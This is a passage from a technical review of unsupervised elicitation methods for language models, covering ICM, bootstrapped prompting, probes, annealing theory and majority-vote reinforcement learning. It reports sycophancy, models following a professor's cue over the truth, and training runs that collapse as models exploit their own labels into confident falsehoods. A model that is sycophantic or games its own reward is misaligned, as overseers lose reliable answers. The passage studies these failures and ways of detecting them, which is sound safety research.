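Most of the evidence that the true labelling doesn't score best comes from tasks where researchers knew of an alternative. Wen and colleagues conclude from ICM's failure on the poems about the sun that their method has a basic limit and can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the model. But nothing in the prompt identified the intended concept, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a developer asks for the truth and the model knows it.

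Canavan and colleagues tested that situation. They asked an 8-billion-parameter model which of two solutions to a maths problem was more correct, and added a cue that favoured one solution at random. In one version, the prompt said that a professor had given one of the answers, which tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people. In another, one solution had extra punctuation, such as exclamation marks. In a third, one solution was written in the past or future tense.

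The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the punctuation cue and within 2 points with the tense cue. Labels that follow any of these cues are equally consistent, so consistency can't explain the difference. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion is more salient to the model.

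Accuracy can fall by 10 points even if the cue replaces the truth on only some problems. A method with 80% accuracy would fall to 70% if it followed the professor on a third of the problems and judged the others as before. The resulting labelling would mix two concepts and would be harder to recognise than one that follows the cue throughout.

Concepts that occur naturally in the data had larger effects. On the political statements described at the start, which come from the LIAR dataset, nearly every method followed political leaning when asked for factual correctness. The exceptions combined the votes of many probes. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method followed it. The wording of the prompt therefore wasn't enough to select the less salient concept.

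The result was similar on Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. When the task was to label whether comments were sexually explicit, nearly every unsupervised method produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, they matched sexual explicitness. The exception this time was bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly relabels the items using its previous answers as examples.

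Canavan and colleagues tested prompting methods and probes, but not ICM itself. They used bootstrapped prompting because earlier experiments had found that its labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less computation to produce. Bootstrapped prompting, the tested method most similar to ICM, failed on LIAR but avoided the wrong concept on Civil Comments. However, it never calculates mutual predictability and has no step that rejects a worse labelling. The failures in the study make it quite likely that salient rivals would mislead ICM too, but they don't show that the rival labellings score better than the true one.

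### Rare labels and questions without answers

Benchmarks usually have balanced golden labels, but a developer may want to find something rare. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of safe or malicious computer commands and varied the share of safe ones in the training set. They measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where 50% is chance. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded 75%. A probe trained on labelled examples from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 87% with the larger model.

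The calibrated model helps explain why rare labels are difficult. Suppose 1% of sequences are malicious, and one sequence contains commands that are 20 times as common in malicious sequences as in safe ones. The probability that it is malicious is still only $20/(20+99)$, or 17%, so the best-scoring labelling marks it as safe. If no sequence is more suspicious than that, the best-scoring labelling marks every sequence as safe, which is 99% accurate but misses every attack. A developer could still use the model's probabilities to rank the sequences for inspection, but the True/False labels don't contain that information.

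Some questions have no correct label. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about how society ought to be, and wanted methods to be confident only about the maths. They measured how much of the variation in truth scores came from the maths solutions. A share of 50% would mean that a method was about equally confident on both kinds of item, and no unsupervised method reached 60%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a post about the same work, also reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all politically liberal answers as correct.

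So a method can produce confident, orderly labels even when there is no fact for them to match. A developer who saw only those labels might conclude that the model had found something real.

### Moral judgements

Moral questions are a natural use for label search because people disagree about them and good labels are scarce. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applied ICM to four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday judgements from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. The chat versions of the same models did worse, even with human-labelled examples in the prompt.

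Accuracy varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several moral frameworks. The table shows accuracy without examples and then with ICM.

| Model | Commonsense morality | Utilitarian comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65% → 86% | 52% → 60% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 67% → 96% | 49% → 60% |

The utilitarian items are questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that these require weighing consequences, which current models do poorly. Either the intended labelling doesn't score best on these items or the search doesn't reach it, and the accuracy figures don't show which.

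Even the good results don't show that ICM can find moral truth as distinct from moral opinion. The reference labels in both datasets are people's judgements. The Norm Bank paper describes the dataset as a record of what its participants thought, and ETHICS leaves out scenarios on which annotators disagreed. On the scenarios that remain in ETHICS, a search for truth and a search for popular opinion would return the same labels.

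Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias, using 8,094 statements that people of a certain identity have, or should have, a certain human right. A model makes an error if it fails to affirm the right. The pretrained models made errors on about 12% of the statements, their chat versions on about 10%, and ICM on about 4%. However, marking every statement True would produce no errors, and the statements are similar enough that a model could easily predict the same label for all of them. The improvement may be real, but a partial collapse to the label True would also lower the error rate.

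### Which model should do the scoring?

The best-scoring labelling depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues compared three kinds of model from the Qwen3 family: base models, trained only to predict text; chat models, also trained on human preferences; and reasoning models, further trained on problems with checkable answers. They used each one to calculate the coherence of answers that eight other models had written to open-ended research questions. They then measured how well coherence tracked the eight models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses.

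Small base, reasoning and chat models performed similarly. As size increased, the agreement between coherence and the ratings improved fastest for base models and slowest for chat models, with reasoning models in between. Qiu and colleagues conclude that training on preferences weakens the link between coherence and accuracy, and that training on checkable problems partly restores it.

This fits the practice of Wen and colleagues, who normally run ICM on pretrained models without further training. The evidence is thin, though. With only eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and LMArena ratings measure what people prefer rather than what is true. If people prefer confident or well-written falsehoods, a model whose coherence tracks their votes could be a poor guide to truth. The result supports starting with a base model, but it doesn't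 justify trusting its best-scoring labels.

### Scoring the golden labels

Researchers could answer this question for any benchmark by comparing the golden labelling's score with the score of the labelling that the search found. This takes little compute, but no published study seems to report it. Wen and colleagues, for example, report how accurate their trained models are, but not how the golden labels score.

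Scoring the true labelling of 128 items would take 128 predictions, each with the other 127 golden labels in the prompt. The search probably needs around 20,000 predictions for a dataset this size, since it runs two to four iterations per item and recalculates the probability of every current label each time. When the search stops, the score of the labelling it found is already known.

The golden labelling of GSM8K is almost certainly not the most coherent one, and it probably isn't even metastable. A model trained on golden GSM8K labels had an accuracy of 78.1% on new items. If it would do about as well on training items whose labels it hadn't seen, then roughly 22% of the golden labels differ from the label the model would predict from all the others. When a model's predictions are consistent with one another, changing any such label to the predicted one makes the whole labelling more probable.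 It is still unknown how far the golden labelling falls short of the best score, and whether the better-scoring labellings stay close to it or follow a different concept.

If the golden labels scored higher than the labels that the search found, the search would have stopped too early. If they scored lower, the size of the gap would be informative. For a calibrated model and independent items, the expected gap per item is

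$$(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the more probable label. This is 0.277 nats at 80% and never exceeds 0.28. A much larger gap would mean that the model is overconfident, that the labels depend strongly on one another, or that a rival concept is organising them.

A small gap wouldn't rule out a rival. In the earlier example of two unrelated concepts, the rival labelling scored only 0.04 nats per item higher than the true one, although half of its labels were wrong. Comparing confidence with accuracy would reveal the problem, because the model gave the rival's labels a probability of about 91%. If the items were independent and the model calibrated, confidence and accuracy would be nearly equal.

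Strongly dependent labels need a different comparison, because even a calibrated model can give each label a high probability given the others and still be wrong about all of them, as with the five items. Researchers could draw many labellings from the model at a temperature of 1 and check whether the golden labelling's score is typical of theirs. If it scored far below nearly all of them, ordinary uncertainty would be unlikely to explain the gap.

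This test would be most useful on tasks where methods have already failed, such as the poems and LIAR. On LIAR, researchers could use the prompt for factual correctness to score both the reference labels for political leaning and those for factual correctness. If the political labels scored higher, a better search would only follow political leaning more closely. If the factual labels scored higher, the remaining task would be to get the search to reach them.

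## Does the search reach the best-scoring labelling?

ICM can undo only very small mistakes, so the labelling it reaches depends mostly on its first labels and on how the model interprets them. This limited search seems to be enough on standard benchmarks, because much cruder methods do about as well. In several experiments, however, accuracy rose and then fell as the search continued.

### How much the annealing can undo

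With $\alpha = 50$, ICM's temperature falls from 0.2 nats of mutual predictability at the start to about 0.026 nats by step 1,000. The table shows how often the program accepts a drop of a given size, according to the published formula.

| Fall in mutual predictability | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 90% | 72% | 57% | 46% |
| 0.1 nats | 61% | 19% | 6% | 2% |
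| 0.5 nats | 8% | 0.03% | 1 in a million | 3 in a billion |

A fall of 0.1 nats is tiny, equivalent to the probability of one label dropping from 90% to 81% while nothing else changes. When the 128-item runs by Wen and colleagues ended, somewhere between steps 250 and 500, the program accepted a fall this small only 3 or 4% of the time.

Barriers between rival concepts are probably much larger. In the earlier toy example of 100 items and two unrelated concepts, mutual predictability has to fall by about 28 nats on the way from the true labelling to the rival one. This barrier grows with the number of items, so the search can move between concepts most easily near the start, when it has labelled only a few.

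### What annealing theory promises

Simulated annealing does come with a guarantee. Define the depth of a metastable state as the smallest rise in energy that a search must accept to get from there to a state with lower energy. In *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988), Bruce Hajek considered searches whose temperature at step $t$ is

$$T(t) = \frac{c}{\log(1+t)}.$$

Hajek proved that when simulated annealing uses temperature $c/\log(1+t)$ at step $t$, the probability of being in a ground state approaches 1 if and only if $c$ is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not a global minimum.

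The National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) gives a simple argument for this condition. Each attempt to leave a trap of depth $d$ succeeds with probability about $e^{-d/T}$, which is roughly $t^{-d/c}$ under this schedule. If $d = c/2$, the probability falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the first 500 attempts produce about 43 escapes on average. If $d = 2c$, the probability falls as $1/t^2$, and even an endless run produces fewer than two escapes on average. Nearly all of these are expected in the first few steps, so a search that enters the trap later will probably stay there forever.

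ICM's temperature approaches $10.1/\log n$ after many steps, so $c$ is about 10.1 units of score, which equals 0.2 nats with $\alpha = 50$ and 0.5 nats with $\alpha = 20$. If the theorem applied to ICM, it would cover only traps no deeper than $c$.

Even then, the guarantee applies only to a search with unlimited time. Suppose the search can leave a trap only by changing one particular label out of 128, and the program tries a random label at each step. If the trap is 0.1 nats deep and the search is still in it at step 500, the expected number of escapes would reach one at about step 15,000. For a trap at the limit of 0.2 nats, it would reach one at about step $10^{155}$.

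The theorem also assumes that the search can get from any state to any other, but ICM can't, because it proposes only the label that the model currently rates most likely. Once every item has that label and no constraint is broken, ICM has no changes left to propose, and a higher temperature wouldn't help. A standard annealing program would sometimes try a less likely label and might leave that state. The figure of 0.2 nats is therefore only a rough scale for the temperature's effect. Qiu and colleagues describe ICM as a hill-climbing process, which seems about right.

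### Starting points

ICM is close to hill climbing, so it should be sensitive to its starting point, but it is sensitive only to some kinds of start. It often gets stuck when every item is labelled at the start, and works much better when it starts with eight labelled items.

Wen and colleagues tested how much those eight starting labels matter, using TruthfulQA and a model with 8 billion parameters. Random labels gave about the same average accuracy as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs. When all eight were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. Wen and colleagues explain that the program returns to earlier items and can gradually correct their labels.

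About one random start in seven has at least six wrong labels out of eight, so bad starts are common enough to have lowered the average if they usually ruined a run. The basin that ICM reaches from a small start therefore seems to be wide on this dataset. The leak in TruthfulQA's consistency rule may have helped, though, since a confident label on one response could lead to corrected labels on several others.

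Wen and colleagues don't report scores, so a run they describe as trapped may have stopped at a poor score or found a false labelling with a very good one.

### Cheap methods that do about as well

Shrivastava and colleagues found that simple methods do well on the datasets Wen and colleagues had used, which is evidence against a landscape full of deep traps. Their simplest method puts a few examples with random labels into the prompt. On Alpaca, one such example brought the model within a percentage point of its accuracy with golden examples. Compared with a prompt without examples, four of them raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA. Since random labels contain no information about the answers, the examples must have helped by showing the model the format of the task.

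Random labels weren't enough on every task. On GSM8K, the model never scored above about 61% with random labels, but it reached about 68% with golden examples. To close this gap, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping. They had the model guess answers without examples, used those guesses as examples in eight-example prompts, and then used the resulting answers as examples in 128-example prompts. More rounds or more examples added at most one or two points. For guessing an author's gender, one round was enough to match golden examples.

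Starting the search from the answers the model gave with random examples, rather than its guesses without examples, also made little difference. This small test suggests that both starting points lie in the same basin.

ICM often got stuck when it started from the model's own guesses on every item, but bootstrapping starts from the same kind of guesses and improves on them. ICM may therefore get stuck because of how it updates labels. It changes one label while all the other doubtful labels stay in the prompt. Bootstrapping replaces all the labels at once, and in early rounds each answer depends on only eight examples. The two groups used different prompts and code, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

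Simple methods are also much faster. The compute ICM needs grows with the square of the dataset's size. Shrivastava and colleagues report that ICM took hours to label 256 items with a 70-billion-parameter model on four H200 chips, while bootstrapping with up to 32 examples labelled 1,000 items in a few minutes. A developer could run bootstrapping from dozens of different starts in the time one ICM run takes, and compare the final labellings.

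The good results didn't extend to larger training sets. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. Training on all of them with golden labels added about 10 points of accuracy. Most of the simple methods didn't improve, and some collapsed to between 50 and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse, but the extra data still didn't improve accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this scale.

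The landscape looks easy to search on small, balanced benchmarks where no false labelling scores nearly as well as the true one. The collapse on larger sets happened when the model produced new labels between training steps, so each mistake could influence later labels.

### Resampling answers for forty rounds

Qiu and colleagues followed a search for longer, using Gibbs sampling on written answers to maths problems. Each run used 100 GSM8K problems and a 1-billion-parameter model. In each of 40 rounds, the program kept some of the current answers as examples and resampled the others.

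Qiu and colleagues anchored the sampling to make the collapses seen in preliminary runs less common. Each new answer was equally likely to come from a prompt with the current answers or from the run's starting prompt. As a result, the search no longer optimizes purely for coherence. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 runs for each setting.

| Answers kept in each round | Start | Final round | Average of each run's best round |
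|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.9% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
| 45% | 24.9% | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| 65% | 24.9% | 31.9% | 38.4% |
| 85% | 24.9% | 27.7% | 34.6% |

The gain from start to finish is real. Accuracy on 200 questions that the search never used also rose, from roughly 30% to 40%.

The last column averages the best round of every run, whenever it occurred, so its 45.9% includes each run's luckiest round. With 100 problems and an accuracy of 35.6%, chance alone moves the score by about 4.8 points from round to round. The best of 40 independent rounds would be about 10 points above the average, or 46%, even if nothing had changed during the run. For the other three settings, the same calculation gives a higher peak than the one reported. Successive rounds aren't independent, so chance has a smaller effect than this, but these averages still can't show that accuracy typically peaked and then fell.

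The best round was number 19.6 on average, which is about the middle of the run. That average does not by itself show that most of the improvement happens in the first 20 rounds or so, which is what Qiu and colleagues conclude. The standard error of 1.6 rounds over 100 runs implies a standard deviation of about 16, compared with about 12 if the best round were equally likely to fall anywhere. With a spread that wide, many runs must have peaked close to the beginning and many others close to the end. Apparently some runs kept improving, while others found good answers early and lost them.

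The standard deviation of accuracy across runs also rose, from 4.8 points at the start to 8.0 at the end, when chance would account for only about 4.8. This is consistent with different runs settling in different basins, some much better than others. The model's developers report 44.4% on GSM8K with a different prompt, so the average run may have ended well short of what the model can do.

Qiu and colleagues compare the collapses to cooling too quickly, and recommend a moderate temperature and stopping early. However, stopping at the right moment requires detecting that accuracy has started to fall. Shrivastava and colleagues object that an unsupervised method can't assume it has a good enough validation set for this, especially if accuracy is good only for a short period.

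### Models that learn from their own votes

Reinforcement learning on agreement among a model's own answers gives the clearest evidence of a search settling on a confident mistake. For each question, the program samples several answers, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the answers that match it. Each update changes the model, as in the scalable variant of ICM, so the energy landscape changes too.

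Many different sets of answers tie for the highest reward. A model earns the full reward if it gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question, whether that answer is right or wrong. With ten possible answers to each of 100 questions, $10^{100}$ sets of answers earn a perfect score.

The starting point largely decides which of them the model reaches. *Co-RL* (2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers correctly. If the program takes three samples each time, its formula makes the average rate of change proportional to

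$$p^2(1-p)^2(2p-1),$$

which is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. A model that starts at 55% drifts towards always being right, and one that starts at 45% drifts towards always being wrong. The point in between is the boundary between two basins. With more than two possible answers, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that the probability of the model's initially favourite answer converges to 1, even if it is false.

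Chance matters when two answers start out close together. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three small models on ten-option multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers. In the simplest version of their theory, the runner-up still wins 31% of the time when the leader is ahead by half the accumulated sampling noise, and about 2% of the time when the lead is twice the noise. The outcome is settled well before the model becomes confident, because any lead an answer gains makes it more likely to win the next vote.

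In a real network, an update to one answer also changes the others, and this can move the boundary so far that the answer that started second becomes the most likely to win. When Hwang and colleagues trained 64 questions together, the initially leading answer won on 68% of them, compared with 83% without this effect. They also continued training on 1,792 questions where confidence in one answer had reached 95%, and no other answer overtook it on any of them.

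Settling on the leading answer is harmless if that answer is usually right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions, so the method is least reliable where people would most like help.

Over longer training, accuracy often rises and then falls. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) found this pattern with rewards for agreement and for confidence. In its analysis, all these rewards sharpen the preferences that the model already has, which helps when the model's confidence matches correctness and fails badly when it doesn't. The timing of the collapse depended much more on the model's initial preferences than on engineering choices. Earlier work reviewed in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also found an initial improvement, followed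 by a collapse as the model learned to exploit its own labels.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give good evidence on the other side in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They argue that studying one question at a time is misleading, because each update combines many questions. In the models they measured, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output at practical batch sizes. Wrong votes on unrelated questions push the model in unrelated directions, so over 256 questions these errors add up to only about 16 times the size of a typical one, while the correct votes push partly in the same direction and add up much faster.

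Wilson and colleagues found that, in five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from golden labels, within measurement error. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Reversing up to 30% of the golden labels at random preserved the update's direction, but reversing the same share according to a rule that applied to every question destroyed it.

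These results are compatible with the lock-in that Hwang and colleagues observed, because those experiments followed between one and 64 questions until each was decided, while Wilson and colleagues examined single updates from large, varied batches. Wilson and colleagues also found that training on golden labels still ended ahead. They expect majority votes to fail where many questions share an error, such as a popular misconception, and a rival concept in label search is an error of this kind.

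Repetition and scale may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors could accumulate when training repeats the same questions. But a study by He and colleagues found that training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when the model's initial majority answer was wrong on every question.

### Rising or falling score

Shrivastava and colleagues didn't reproduce ICM's published results, although they used the official code and Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the ones behind those results. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 items. On the gender task, it reached about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

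Wen and colleagues had doubted their results because they seemed too good, so they repeated the experiment several times on different datasets, and again on a copy of the data without any golden labels. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model, the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method evidently worked for them, so the released code may differ from what they ran, or the results may vary a lot from run to run. A stray space at the end of the prompt made the model's answers worse, but the original experiments had it too, so it can't explain the difference.

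The decline on the gender task may not be a failure of the search. If the first half of the labels were 65% accurate and the second half 55%, perhaps because the program labelled easier items first, overall accuracy would fall from 65% to 60% without any earlier label getting worse. The result is still poor, since Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% on this task with no examples, using a better prompt.

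The collapse on Alpaca needs another explanation. Suppose accuracy peaked at 75% when the program had labelled half of the 256 items. If it had kept those labels, the other half would have to be only about 17% accurate to bring the total down to 46%. It is more likely that the program changed many correct labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues don't report the score, so we can't tell why accuracy fell. If the score rose as accuracy fell, the search was working as designed and moving towards a false labelling that scores better than the more accurate one. If the score fell too, the search was failing to find higher-scoring labellings, and slower changes or a stricter accept rule might have kept the more accurate labels.

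The published accept rule rarely accepts a large fall in the score. At step 100, adding a label to which the model gives a probability of one half lowers the score by about 35 units, unless the label makes older ones easier to predict. The program would accept such a fall with a probability of about four in a billion. If it follows this rule and still labels nearly every item, it must therefore be finding labels that the model predicts with confidence, or that make the others more predictable. This suggests that the program has reached a false labelling with a high score.

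One possible explanation is that the labels partly collapsed to a single value, which is the usual outcome on Alpaca without consistency constraints and would give an accuracy close to 50%. Counting the True labels in the final set would quickly show whether this happened. The released code may also apply a looser rule than the paper describes, in which case the score could have fallen after all.

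Logging the score and the accuracy together would settle the question, as long as the comparison uses the same items, because the total score tends to fall as the program adds labels, even in a healthy run. Researchers could take the items that had labels when accuracy peaked and compare the score of those labels with the score of the same items' final labels. For 128 items, this takes only 256 predictions.

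## Can a false labelling be detected or excluded?

The checks suggested so far compare scores with golden labels, which a developer who needs label search doesn't have. The developer can still find out whether the search has several possible outcomes, but needs some trusted information to tell which one is true. The amount needed depends on whether the search has already found the true labelling.

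### Comparing independent runs

Physicists study the states of a spin glass by running several independent copies of the same system and calculating the overlap between each pair. They don't need to know in advance what the states look like. A developer could do the same with label search by running it from different random starts on the same items.

Suppose ten runs on 1,000 items end on two unrelated concepts, six on one and four on the other. Of the 45 pairs of runs, the 15 within the first group and the 6 within the second have an overlap of 1, and the other 24 have an overlap close to 0. If some runs return reversed labels, some overlaps of 1 become −1, so only the absolute value matters. With $M$ equally likely unrelated outcomes, about $1/M$ of the pairs would match. Here 21 of the 45 pairs match, or 47%, which correctly suggests two outcomes.

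The three views of label search predict different patterns:

| Overlaps between runs, ignoring the sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nearly all close to 1 | One labelling and its reversal dominate |
| A few separate values, such as 0 and 1 | A few concepts compete, as Burns expected |
| A broad spread, or nearly all close to 0 | Many concepts compete, or the runs got trapped |

The scores help distinguish the two explanations in the last row. Rival concepts that are about equally salient should score about the same, while trapped runs should have varied scores that improve with a slower search.

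A rival concept that is usually right is harder to spot. If truth and popular opinion agree on 95% of the items, their overlap is 0.9. Two runs that follow the same concept also have this overlap if each makes random errors on about 2.6% of the items. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would have to check which items the runs disagree on. Random errors fall on different items in each pair of runs, but a rival concept produces disagreements on the same 5% every time.

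Nobody seems to have published these overlaps for ICM. On TruthfulQA, the models that Wen and colleagues trained in three runs averaged 90.9% accuracy. Two models with that accuracy must agree on at least 82% of the answers, which is an overlap of 0.64. On Alpaca, where accuracy was 68%, two models could agree on as few as 36% of them, so the runs may have found quite different labellings.

### When every run agrees on a falsehood

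If every run finds the same salient but false labelling, all the overlaps equal 1 and the overlap test can't detect the error. In the earlier toy example with a stronger rival, a search that always made the best single change reached the truth or its reversal in 12% of runs, so ten runs would all miss both 28% of the time. Ten identical results rule out, with 95% confidence, only another outcome that more than 26% of runs would reach. If the true labelling isn't metastable, no number of runs will find it.

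*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) examines which accuracies are logically possible, given how often several classifiers agree. When two True/False labellings disagree on an item, exactly one of them is right, so if they disagree on a share $d$ of the items, their average accuracy is at most $1 - d/2$. Two unrelated labellings disagree on half the items, so they can't average more than 75%. Disagreement therefore proves that at least one labelling contains errors, but two labellings that agree completely could have any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

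Running the search with several language models would help only if the models made different mistakes, and some recent evidence suggests that they often don't. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four AI judges looked for the step where an AI agent went wrong. Two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than with two older OpenAI models, so the judges formed two groups with different biases. A majority vote would partly reflect how many judges came from each group.

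Models from different companies can also agree more than the evidence justifies. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) measured agreement on 90 items from an astronomy study using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60, while two sets of human annotators had only 0.17. The humans agreed too little to provide a reliable standard for judging the models, but the models' agreement alone would have made the labels look much more dependable than they were.

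*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests whether a detector can recognise false agreement. The table shows how often each detector ranked a false agreement as more suspicious than a true one, where 50% is chance. The columns are for two standard kinds of probe.

| Detector | Labels needed for detection | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same dataset | Yes | 82.4% | 72.8% |
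| Trained on related datasets | From those datasets | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Margin | None | 70.5% | 77.3% |
| Anomaly | None | 62.6% | 57.1% |

The margin, or distance from a probe's decision boundary, is the most useful detector that needs no labels. The anomaly detector, which looks for unusual internal activity, did well on one set of true and false statements but no better than chance on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions. Both detectors normally need labelled examples for training, so "no labels" may apply only to the detection step.

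A detection rate of 77.3% would be useful but far from sufficient. Suppose 10% of agreed answers are wrong, and the detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions of equal width. Checking the most suspicious tenth of the answers would find about 35% of the errors. A salient falsehood could be harder to catch, because a margin detector flags answers the model is unsure of, and in the earlier example of two unrelated concepts the model gave the rival's labels a probability of about 91%.

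Burns's test looks for confident answers to questions that nobody can answer. Here too, confidence might not reflect knowledge, because Canavan and colleagues found overconfidence on political claims with no correct answer.

### Trusted labels as fixed spins

Trusted labels can provide information that agreement doesn't. In the physics model, a trusted label is a spin that the search can't change. It influences the items connected to it, which influence others in turn.

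*Statistical Mechanics of Semi-Supervised Clustering in Sparse Graphs* (2011) analyses this for a network with two equal groups. Zhang, Moore and Zdeborová (2014) extended the analysis to more groups in *Phase transitions in semisupervised clustering of sparse networks*, using belief propagation with some of the labels fixed. With two groups, they found that any fixed fraction of known labels, however small, removes the sharp threshold below which the groups are undetectable. Accuracy then rises smoothly as the links become more informative, but with a tiny fraction of known labels it can still be low when the links carry little information.

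With more groups, known labels can remove a hard regime. In the five-colour problem described earlier, the hard regime runs from about 13.2 to 16 links per point when no colours are known. It shrinks as the fraction of known colours grows, and disappears at about 6%. With fewer known colours, each one mainly helps with nearby points until the fraction reaches a critical value. The information then spreads through the whole network and accuracy jumps.

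Zhang and colleagues also tested two real networks that each have a prominent division besides the true one. One consists of 1,222 political blogs from the 2004 US election, which people had labelled liberal or conservative. With too few known labels, the algorithm often separated heavily linked blogs from lightly linked ones, but it found the political division once it had enough. The other network shows friendships among 34 members of a karate club that split into two factions. Without known labels, dividing the members by number of friends scored better than dividing them by faction, and known labels again corrected the result.

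The labels made it easier for the search to enter the basin of the correct division. When the algorithm also had to estimate the model's parameters, the labels made the correct division score best. A better model can have the same effect without labels. Zhang and colleagues note that a version that allows blogs to have different numbers of links recovers the political division well on its own.

### Choosing a candidate or steering the search

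The number of trusted labels a developer needs depends on the purpose. Choosing among $M$ known candidates takes about $\log_2 M$ bits, regardless of dataset size. If there are two candidates and one is exactly right, one reliable label on an item where they disagree is enough to identify it. With 1,024 unrelated candidates, the chance that at least one false candidate matches all of 17 randomly chosen labels is less than 1%.

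Real candidates are rarely exactly right, so choosing between them takes a few more labels. Suppose one candidate is 80% accurate, another is 50% accurate, and they disagree on half the items. The better candidate is then right on 80% of the disputed items. With a trusted label for one disputed item, we would choose the better candidate 80% of the time. With labels for nine, going by the majority, we would choose it 98% of the time.

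Choosing among candidate labellings works only if at least one of them is good. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a similar limit for systems that learn concepts without supervision and match them to human labels afterwards. A few labels can correct a system that has swapped the names of 4 and 8, but renaming can't separate two digits that the system has given the same name. In label search, trusted labels can likewise correct a reversed labelling, but they can't turn a labelling by political leaning into one by factual correctness.

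If the truth isn't on the list, the developer has to steer the search towards it, which takes many more labels. Return to the toy model with two unrelated concepts, where truth has strength 1 and the rival 1.2. Fix a share $\alpha$ of the $N$ items at their true labels. If the remaining items follow the rival, the energy is

$$E = -\frac{N}{2}\left[\alpha^2 + 1.2\,(1-\alpha)^2\right],$$

while the true labelling has energy $-N/2$. The truth scores better only when $\alpha$ exceeds $1/11$, or about 9%. That is 91 labels for 1,000 items and 910 for 10,000.

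A quick search from random labels needs fewer fixed labels, because they favour the true labelling from the start. The table gives approximate results for a search that visits the items in random order. It counts only runs that end on the true labelling, not on its reversal.

| Items | Trusted labels | Best-scoring labelling follows | Quick search ends on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | Rival | 22% |
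| 1,000 | 50 | Rival | 71% |
| 1,000 | 100 | Truth | 96% |
| 10,000 | 100 | Rival | 53% |

The number of trusted labels needed grows in proportion to the size of the dataset for a thorough search, but only with its square root for a quick one. With too few trusted labels, a developer would again do better to run several quick searches and choose among the results than to optimise one search thoroughly.

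These figures are theoretical, and nobody seems to have tested them on a language model. The ICM runs that started with eight golden labels didn't test them, because the program could change those labels later. A test of steering would keep the trusted labels in every prompt and vary their number.

### Ensembles and easier tasks

Trusted labels may be available only for an easier task. Canavan and colleagues tested two ways to use such labels or manage without them.

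The first method was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some of them would detect the truth. The probes were either random directions or the directions of greatest variation in the model's activity. One version added the probes one at a time and reversed any probe that disagreed with the group so far on at least half the items. Another gave more weight to probes that did well at comparing the sizes of numbers, an easy task. A probe that ranked 90% of the number pairs correctly got about 55 times the weight of a probe that performed at chance.

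The second was to train a single probe on both kinds of data. Its loss combines the CCS loss on the difficult, unlabelled items with a supervised loss on the easy, labelled ones. The unsupervised part should find concepts that matter in the difficult data, and the easy labels should exclude the irrelevant ones. Canavan and colleagues also describe a related strategy, which finds candidates without labels and then uses easy labels to select the truthful one.

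The ensembles clearly succeeded only on the LIAR political statements. There, ensembles built from the directions of greatest variation followed factual correctness more closely than political leaning, while every other method did the opposite. The same ensembles failed on Civil Comments, where they still detected toxicity when the target was sexual explicitness. Voting strengthens an unintended feature if most probes detect it. Perhaps political leaning dominated only the first few directions in LIAR, so the others could outvote it, while toxicity affected more of them in Civil Comments.

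Easy labels had mixed results too. When the training sets contained almost entirely safe computer commands, the larger model's probe trained only on the easy task of comparing numbers beat every ensemble and combined probe, so adding unsupervised information apparently made the result worse. The smaller model's probe trained only on the easy task scored just 67%. Easy labels also didn't make any method clearly more confident about maths problems than about political claims with no correct answer.

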